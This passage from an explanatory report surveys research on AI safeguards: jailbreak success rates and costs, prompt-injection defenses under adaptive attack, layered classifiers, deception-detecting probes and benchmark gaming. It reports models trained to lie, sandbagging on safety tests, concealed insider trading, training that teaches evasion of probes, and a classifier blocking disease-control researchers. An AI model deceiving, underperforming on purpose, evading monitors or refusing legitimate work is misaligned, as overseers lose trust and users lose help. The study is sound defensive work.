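A score based only on refusals would favor a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that also counts how often a model answers harmless requests of the same kinds, though it gives refusals more weight. One of the index's five tests checks whether refusals withstand common jailbreaking techniques. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions, so for now a high score is mainly evidence about common attacks.

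An important weakness of Franco's comparison across versions is that the attacker model used against Fable 5.1 was newer than the one used against the other two. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised all the rates about equally, whereas Fable 5.1 did much worse than Fable 5 under one-shot rewording and only somewhat worse under search. But an attacker that writes better might make the most difference under one-shot rewording, where the gap was largest, because only a search can recover from a poor first attempt. Franco did not rerun the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker, and is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size.

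The ranking of the models also depends on how many judges must agree. If one judge's vote is enough, Opus 4.8 is the most vulnerable model, at 10.4% across the two shared attacks, compared with 9.9% for Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, the rate falls to 1.4% for Opus 4.8 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. One judge confirmed only 20% of the flagged answers while the others confirmed 58% to 67%, so a unanimous verdict depends largely on that judge. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

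The true rates could be higher than reported, because the panel never saw successes that the automatic scorer missed. They could also be lower in commercial products, which may have filters and account monitoring that the study did not model.

### Why another test found no way through

FAR.AI's results from July 2026 look much better for Fable 5. Timm and colleagues built jailbreaks by combining 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. The components can form more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. A jailbreak counted as *universal* if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five subject areas. To save money, the team dropped any jailbreak that failed on more than half of a small first sample.

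| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 chosen | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and keeps drawing combinations until one works. For Grok 4.5, that takes about 16 draws on average, and earlier results don't guide later draws.

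The two studies differ first in what counts as success. Franco counted one harmful answer to one request, and the attacker could fit the wording to that request. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it required to work on at least 54 of 72 requests. This difference matters when comparing the results for Opus 4.8, which both studies tested. Franco's search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any subject. An attacker who needs a single answer may need only the kind of success Franco measured, but one with a long project and many questions would benefit much more from a universal jailbreak.

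FAR.AI also left out every attack that adapts to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, but running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The two studies agree on fixed attacks, which almost never worked on Fable 5 in Franco's tests either. Finally, FAR.AI tested the subjects developers have worked hardest on. Franco's search succeeded against Fable 5 on 0.6% of cybersecurity requests, but on 10.2% of child safety requests.

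The 1,000 random draws turned up no universal jailbreaks, but at 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of the 100 million combinations, or about 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks. The automatic evaluator also missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified in a sample. If it missed them evenly across requests, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%, and one that worked on 90% would fall short. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

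The tester's choices multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, but mostly in the subjects where random draws had already succeeded most. So for these attacks, random sampling was a good guide to where a knowledgeable person would succeed. It may be a poorer guide to where an adaptive search would succeed, because such a search can go beyond the 67 components.

A newer version isn't reliably safer in either study. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, whereas the tester's choices had produced ten for Grok 4.3. In the other subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 in child safety under search, from 10.2% to 5.5%, but it became much easier to persuade.

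The field also lacks a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work, and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). On such a scale, a wording that Franco's search fitted to one request would probably rate much lower for how widely it works than one of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks.

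### Skilled people with time

Neither study tested whether a skilled person could find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by adapting to its answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs this kind of test on leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. FAR.AI did not make this comparison.

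Getting answers to requests about biological misuse took an expert ten minutes with one system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. These times aren't fully comparable, because the seven hours include developing a new attack, while the ten minutes cover only finding and applying a public one, not the time someone else spent discovering it. Part of the improvement may therefore be that familiar attacks had stopped working, which testing with a fixed library of known attacks could also have shown.

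Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, gives similar contrasts within a single period in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking and what they learned from earlier models, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

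The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that testers obtained a feasible attack plan from each in less than 12 hours. In every case the safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers got around them with common methods. The 12 hours cover producing an entire plan, so they aren't directly comparable with the institute's times. The test also involved only one plan per chatbot, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

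Persistence within a single conversation can also overcome refusals. Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns when asking about biological weapons, according to The Next Web. Across 15 models from five companies, their attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time.

More recent figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models and uses the attacks that contestants find in its own tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

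| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In its November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success within six tries at a rate of 11.4%, 24 tries at 2.9%, and about 230 tries at 0.3%. Real attackers may need more tries because similar attacks tend to fail together, or fewer because they learn from failures.

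### Defenses that look strong until the attacker adapts

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests also appears in *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The agent can't just refuse everything, because it still has to finish the user's task. A 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues found that twelve published defenses failed once attackers could adapt to them.

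He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defenses on two small open models and recorded the success rates of the most effective fixed attack and the most effective adaptive attack on each defense. On Qwen3 4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks, and the average increase across the two models was 15.8 points. Some of the defenses that did best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

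Those figures may overstate the effect of adapting. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen from cases where the models were vulnerable. That selection would tend to raise the success rate even if the attacker never adapted.

They also tested the obvious remedy of training a model on attacks that another model had learned to produce. Success rates fell for attacks like those used in training, but rose from 25.7% to 30.7% for one family of attacks that had been left out. The attacking model had settled on two templates that worked and produced variations on them, so more examples gave the defender little new to learn from. KataGo's opponents similarly tended to stop after finding one or two kinds of ring.

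He et al. then rewarded the attacking model for finding strategies unlike its earlier ones. They also trained the defender to check whether each action follows from the user's task, which the attacker can't rewrite. Most earlier defenses had tried to recognize hidden instructions, whose wording the attacker controls. Under six adaptive attacks, the new defense failed on average 2.9% of the time on one model and 3.8% on the other. The improvement is large, but the exact rates are uncertain because each attack had only 40 cases, which gives 7 and 9 failures out of 240.

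### What layered classifiers changed

Several companies now screen each conversation with *classifiers*, which are separate from the main model. An input classifier checks the user's message before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Some systems also monitor the main model's written reasoning or use probes on its activations. An attacker must then write a message that gets past the input classifier and still gets the main model to help. The answer must also get past the output classifier while containing what the attacker wants.

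An attacker has to get a request past the input classifier and still have the main model understand it, and a disguise that achieves the first may prevent the second. A block can also give the attacker less information for improving the next attempt than a partial answer would. But if the same input can fool several layers of defense, the layers together protect less than their separate failure rates suggest.

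The UK AI Security Institute links the increase from ten minutes to seven hours to extra layers of protection, including monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, new safety training, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Because companies made these changes together, the comparison can't show how much the classifiers contributed. The contrast between subjects is more informative because the same model took five hours to break for biological misuse and ten minutes for other requests, so general ability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes the difference to the company's dedicated work on a narrow set of requests.

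General ability has also predicted robustness poorly across many models. In data from a public contest, the institute found that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A more capable model can be harder to protect if it understands disguised messages that a weaker classifier does not.

Layered defenses have taken time to work well. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its own layered defenses with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues credit the strength of the two best models in their tests to more than a year of finding and fixing weaknesses. Stricter screening can also block legitimate work. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

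None of this applies to models with published weights, because anyone who runs such a model can leave out the classifiers. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why the cost of an attack matters

A safeguard that a determined expert can break may still stop most people who would misuse a model. Few of them have an expert's skill, and some will give up after a few refusals. A longer search also gives the company more chances to notice the attacker and close the account. Raising the time an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours therefore reduces the number of successful attackers, though nobody has measured by how much.

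Refusals that are hard to get past can also give society time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn that AI has a dangerous capability and when malicious users can easily obtain it. During that period, a government could strengthen its defenses, and researchers could use the same capability for beneficial work.

A cost of more than $14,000 to get past one model's refusals does little to stop someone who can get the same help from another model for $58. The higher cost matters most when the well-defended model can do something that the others can't.

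A universal jailbreak may take an expert seven hours to develop, but if the expert publishes it, other people can copy it in minutes. How long it keeps working depends on how quickly the AI company responds. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Better reporting could get jailbreaks fixed sooner, even if it didn't make new ones harder to find.

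The money and time needed for an attack can fall as well as rise. Franco's attacker was an open-weight model running on local hardware, with no human expert involved, and Davies says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenses have improved. A price or number of hours applies to one search budget and one set of tools, so it needs updating when either changes, even if the model stays the same. Developing a model with any given capability also gets cheaper over time, which makes it harder to ensure that every model with that capability has strong safeguards.

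## What do probes for deception show outside the data they were fitted on?

Refusals and classifiers guard against users who ask for harmful things. They help less when the model itself is deceptive, because a model that lies well writes text that looks honest. A probe might still catch the lie, since it works from the model's activations rather than its text. But researchers who want to catch unstaged deception have to fit the probe to examples they staged themselves.

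### Fitting and scoring a probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, usually thousands of them. To fit a linear probe, researchers label examples as honest or deceptive, run the model on each one, and record the activations at one layer. They often average the activations over the tokens of the model's answer, so that each example becomes a single list of numbers, x.

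Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare two ways of turning these lists into a detector. The simpler one takes the average list for deceptive examples, μ⁺, and subtracts the average list for honest ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

A new example's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in θ. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) on deceptive examples and (1, 1) on honest ones. Then θ is (2, 0), so the second activation doesn't affect the score, and an example with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5. The other method, logistic regression, also computes a weighted sum but uses the weights that best separate the two groups.

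Only the training labels connect a probe to deception. If the deceptive examples also differ from the honest ones in some other way, such as the wording of an instruction, the probe may detect that difference instead.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but using the probe as a monitor also requires a threshold for raising an alarm, commonly set so that 1% of ordinary conversations exceed it.

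### From simple facts to insider trading

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published an influential test of these probes, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Apollo team made the training data. Each simple fact appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The team supplied the model's answer, using the same words in both copies, and left its last five tokens out of the fitting. The part used for fitting might end at "The blue whale is the", before "largest" or "smallest". The probe therefore had to rely on the instruction's effect on the activations, which the team hoped would reflect an intention to deceive.

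They then tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B in quite different settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (*sandbagging*). AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026).

This is good evidence of robustness to natural drift. The change from facts about whales to insider trading is large, and nobody had picked the trading scenario for its effect on the probe or trained the model to get a low score. But the transcripts come from only a few settings, so the evidence is weaker than you might expect from their number. It also doesn't show how the probe would do on a model selected for low scores.

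A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a good monitor. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a replication done at the UK AI Security Institute, found that the released code set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the monitor judges an answer by its average score. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive answers caught on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which uses no threshold.

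### How far the result extends

Natarajan and colleagues used the same method to fit a probe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a set in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 on one in which the situation pressures the model to contradict facts it knows. In one case of that kind, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

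The activations did contain the necessary information. For nine of the ten test sets, probes fitted to part of the set reached at least 0.993 on the rest. To see what went wrong, Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes while varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts for 2.5%.

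Picking the best of 16 specialized wordings for each test set raised the average AUROC to 0.797. Some of that gain must be luck, because this is a small best-of-n search over probes. But the wording that came first on one half of a test set also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the gain isn't all luck.

Another possible cause is that the researchers wrote the training answers while the model wrote the test answers. Text that a model did not write is called *off-policy*. It is convenient for fitting probes because nobody has to get the model to lie first, but the model's activations may differ between composing a lie and processing a supplied sentence. In 2026, Kirch and colleagues studied how off-policy training data affects probes. The Gemma results can't isolate this effect because the topics and situations changed as well.

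In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied why a probe fails to transfer. They fitted a probe to role-playing scenarios on Llama 3.1 8B. It reached an AUROC of 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm its insider trading, 0.706 when the model reported on its trades, and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then found the 100 *principal components* of the role-playing activations, the directions in which those activations vary most. Probes restricted to these directions but fitted to the test settings scored between 0.869 and 0.950. So the role-playing data contained usable directions, but the original probe had put its weight on others.

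A search that used labeled test examples found sets of about 8 to 15 components that worked much better. A probe restricted to them, with weights still fitted only to role-playing, reached an AUROC of 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. A developer facing a new kind of deception has no labeled examples of it, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read the examples at either end of each component and judge which components expressed a general contrast. Selecting components this way gave an AUROC of 0.881 on the trading reports. It helped least on sandbagging, the setting that differed most from role-playing, where the AUROC rose only to 0.662.

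### Lies that training put there

In all these tests, a prompt set up the deception. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to deceive without such a prompt. For example, one model assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked. A model that says something false may believe it, so the researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise.

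For a probe made with the Apollo recipe, the median AUROC was 0.91 on lies the model was prompted to tell and 0.75 on lies it was trained to tell. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The probe still scored many lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them.

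Another probe uses the model's activations as it answers yes or no to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" Its balanced accuracy fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. The researchers had fitted it to answers the model wrote itself rather than to off-policy data, which could explain the smaller drop, but so could the follow-up question. None of the 13 models had been under pressure to fool a probe, so the drift from their training was enough to make the probes unreliable.

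### Long inputs and rewritten attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, studies probes with a different target, requests for help with cyberattacks. Its results are still useful here because it tests the same probes under drift and on disguised requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each probe missed.

| Probe | Short requests | Very long inputs | Known jailbreaks | Newly rewritten requests |
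|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Learned weights for tokens, fitted to shorter inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Same, also fitted to very long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest average over any ten neighboring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

Averaging dilutes the signal, because a harmful request that takes up 1,000 tokens of a million-token input contributes a thousandth of the average. Scoring short stretches of text and keeping the highest score solves this, but it also gives a harmless input more chances to be flagged. One probe that kept the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs, though the probe in the last row flagged only 1.2%. Fitting a probe to very long inputs also worked, but training took 22 times as much compute.

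Another Gemini model rewrote each request to disguise the attack, and an automatic check confirmed that the reply was still harmful. The team calls this set "adaptive red teaming", but each request was rewritten only once. The probe in the last row, which had nearly closed the gap on long inputs, still missed 42.5% of the rewritten requests. The team concludes that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

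### Probes that follow the instruction instead of the truth

Probes also fail for reasons unrelated to length or training. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and again as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The paper counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the same model's answer as an ordinary assistant. Such answers misinform the user whether or not playing a role counts as lying.

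A probe made with the Apollo recipe separated true answers from false ones on Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC of 0.862. But every false answer followed a prompt that described a character, and every true one followed the standard prompt, so a probe could do well just by detecting the character. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

To find out what the probe was detecting, they wrote questions on which truth and obedience conflict. For example, the prompt asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets. The probe's AUROC on these questions was 0.170, so it usually rated the correct but disobedient answer as more deceptive. Nearly all the earlier probes they tested did the same.

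von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a new probe to data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that obeying no longer went together with telling the truth. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character prompt. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket questions, which is less impressive because they had designed the training data to remove that particular confusion. Others may remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for known confusions almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

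### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu built a game in which the fitting data give no way to distinguish truth from obedience. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should give the true value to a user who claims to be an ally and the opposite value to one who claims to be a rival.

| User | Secret bit | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
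| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for the truth using only allies, since those are the cases in which the model is honest. In those cases, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same, so fitting a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels and produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. No amount of additional ally data can show which of the two answers the probe tracks.

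With rivals the two answers are opposites, so the choice matters. Say the probe gives scores of 2 and 5 to two rival cases with bit 1, and scores of 4 and 6 to two with bit 0. Of the four ways to pair a 1 with a 0, the 1 scores higher in only one, so the probe's AUROC for the truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer every label flips, the other three pairs become the correct ones, and the AUROC is 0.75. The same reasoning works for any set of scores, with ties counting as half:

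AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time. The probe fitted only to allies then had an average AUROC for the truth of 0.006 across three training runs, and it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly. The activations still contained information about the truth. A probe fitted to both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on them, and reversing the sign of the ally probe's scores would give 0.994. A researcher could easily mistake the 0.006 for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

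Even with perfect aliasing, a probe doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In several of the models whose final-layer probes were reversed, an ally probe at an earlier layer ranked the truth perfectly.

The original Apollo data include instructions to deceive, so they don't have exactly this problem, but they have a related one. Their labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. If both instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate d_h when told to be honest and at rate d_d when told to deceive, the label matches actual lying in a share

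½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases. A model that never lies under the honest instruction and lies 80% of the time under the deceptive one gives a match of 90%. Only the remaining tenth of cases can show whether the probe detects the lie or the instruction.

Jayabahu's main results are limited to this one game, with single-token answers. The probe fitted to both groups had about twice as many examples as the ally probe. It also needed labeled lies, which a developer won't have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy rather than anything the model worked out. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe fitted to both groups was at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely. But no model deceived rivals reliably in that variant. Jayabahu shows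 that aliasing can produce a very low score, but doesn't claim that it explains the failures other researchers have reported.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers comparing a model under two prompts, or before and after training, can fit a new probe in each condition or use one fixed probe throughout. Jayabahu did both with Llama 3.1 8B, changing the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals but not the model's weights. The refitted probes' AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 across 14 wordings. The fixed probe, fitted to allies under a fifteenth wording, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

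The largest gap came from one wording under which both probes classified new ally cases perfectly. On the same rival cases, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Someone who had only refitted the probe would have thought that this wording made the model hide the truth, when it was mostly the probe that had changed. Checking the probe on more honest examples would not have exposed the mistake.

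A frozen probe can be less reliable than a refitted one on new data. Jayabahu fitted probes to both groups in the original game and applied them unchanged to the game with the inferred bit. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A refitted probe can succeed by using a new direction, so only the frozen probe tests whether the old one still works.

### Three explanations for a failed probe

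If a probe works before a round of training and fails afterward, the training may have taught the model to evade it by rewarding low probe scores or something correlated with them. Training a model against a probe can therefore teach it concealment instead of honesty, a possibility named in the title of Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025).

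The activations may also have drifted, so that the old direction no longer corresponds to deception. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 outside the training domain. Reinforcement learning never optimized against the probe in that study, so direct pressure on the probe can't explain the drop. The scores varied so widely between models that it is hard to say whether they were reversed or just unreliable.

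The probe may instead have measured something other than deception from the start, and training only created a situation where this became visible. The character prompts are the clearest evidence that this happens, because von Klinski and colleagues never changed the models' weights.

Cooney and colleagues' experiments show how hard it can be to tell why a probe fails. When they prompted a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, without training it to do so, the Apollo-style probe already did badly, with an AUROC of 0.68. Its failure on the models trained to keep that secret could therefore have happened without any effect of training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.90 on the prompted version and much worse on the trained one, so training does seem to matter for that probe. But the researchers had refitted it for each trained model, so either the activations had changed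 or the new fit had picked out a different feature. Only a controlled comparison could separate the two.

The right repair depends on why the probe failed. After drift, refitting may be enough. If the probe was tracking obedience all along, refitting it to the same kind of data will probably reproduce the error, so the developer needs examples in which telling the truth means disobeying. After evasion, a refitted probe may work again, but if its score goes back into the training objective, training will put the same pressure on the model to evade it.

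## Do evaluations stay informative once something aims at them?

Companies use evaluation results to choose which version of a model to release, and governments may use them to decide which models need stronger safeguards. Anyone affected by such a decision has a reason to aim at the score. Campbell's law predicts that the score will then become less informative, but one of the most careful checks of that prediction in machine learning contradicted it.

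### A decade of reused test images

By 2019, researchers had been trying to raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years. They commonly adjusted a classifier, scored it on the same test images, and kept the changes that helped. This was a search for classifiers that scored well on those images, and many people suspected that some of the reported progress applied only to them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images from the original sources, labeled them under the original instructions, and tested a decade's worth of classifiers on them. Their new version of ImageNet is ImageNetV2, which Taori and colleagues later used to measure robustness to drift.

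Every classifier lost accuracy, but the ranking barely changed.

| Classifier | Original ImageNet test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, let S′ and D′ be the new ones, and let L be a classifier's error rate. The increase in error then has three parts:

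L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)].

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, the amount by which the old test overstates the accuracy of a classifier tuned on it. The second is the *distribution gap*, which is natural drift. The third is random sampling error in the new test, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 new images.

For a single classifier, nobody can separate the first two parts. Recht and colleagues separated them by looking at many. Later classifiers build on more rounds of tuning, so if reuse were to blame, each extra point on the old test should have brought less than a point on the new one. It brought more. On ImageNet the results closely followed the line

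new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

which predicts a drop of 13.6 points for a classifier that scored 60% and 11.4 points for one that scored 80%. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69.

They also showed how easily drift could cause a drop of this size. For each candidate image, they recorded the share of paid workers who agreed that it belonged to its category. They then built three test sets from these images, each using a different selection rule based on this share.

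| Rule for choosing images | Average agreement | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test's agreement | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Agreement of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

No developer had tuned anything on these three sets, so reuse can't explain the 14-point spread between them. The explanation is still incomplete, because accuracy fell by 12 points on the first set even though that set matched the original on this measure. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people labeled the images, but they couldn't identify what made the new ones harder. They also couldn't rule out that reuse accounts for about the same number of points of every classifier's drop, which would leave the slope unchanged.

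### How much can picking a winner inflate a score?

Suppose a developer tests 25 equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score. Each score equals the true value plus some random error, and the typical size of that error is the test's *standard error*. If the errors follow a bell curve, the published score is on average 1.97 standard errors above the true value.

How much two standard errors matter depends on the size of the test. The original ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so a classifier with 83% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.17 points. Picking the best of 25 equally accurate versions would inflate its score by a third of a point, and picking the best of a million would inflate it by less than one point, so this kind of selection can't explain an 11-point drop.

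A search that learned which individual images a classifier got wrong could do far more damage. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why this didn't happen. First, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had shown that a test can stay reliable through a great many adaptive submissions if developers interact with it only in a restricted way, and researchers may have unintentionally followed such a rule. Second, developers trained nearly all the classifiers with similar methods on the same images, so they may have had few truly different candidates to choose from.

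Picking the best of several results distorts small safety tests much more. If a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, the failure rate measured on a 400-question test has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. A developer who tests 25 equally safe versions and ships the one with the best result can expect to report a failure rate of about 3%, even though that version still fails 5% of the time.

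### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, became a target of this kind of selection. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score. Visitors write new questions every day, so it should be hard to score well by memorizing answers. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many unnamed versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release.

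To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error, about 20 points either way, imply a standard error near 11, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable. With that standard error, the best of 25 identical copies would score more than 20 points too high. They then entered two versions that differed, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

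If the versions' true scores also differ, with standard deviation t, the real share of the winner's lead is on average

t² / (t² + s²).

With t and s both equal to 11 points, the best of 25 versions would lead the average version by about 31 points, of which about 15 would be real. Testing 25 versions therefore does give a company a better model, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to choose that model, because it overstates the model's lead. A rating based only on votes cast after the choice would remove this bias.

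Singh and colleagues propose that the site publish every score and allow each company perhaps three private versions at a time. The highest score among three equally good versions is still 0.85 standard errors too high on average, so the limit alone would remove a little over half of the inflation that comes with 25 versions.

Developers also collect data through private versions. When Singh and colleagues increased their entries from one to three, the share of the site's questions that they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To test how useful such data is, they fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the Arena's, but helped little on other tasks.

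The main difference from ImageNet is that companies building language models pick their own training data, while ImageNet developers mostly trained on one fixed set of images. A company can therefore choose data that resembles the test, even when the exact questions are new. *The Leaderboard Illusion* came mostly from people at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained to its organizers. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives, though, and any company with access could repeat it.

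### Questions chosen because models missed them

Evaluators can also search for questions that current models get wrong, which keeps a test difficult but changes the meaning of its score. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a test of this kind that Google released in November 2026. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

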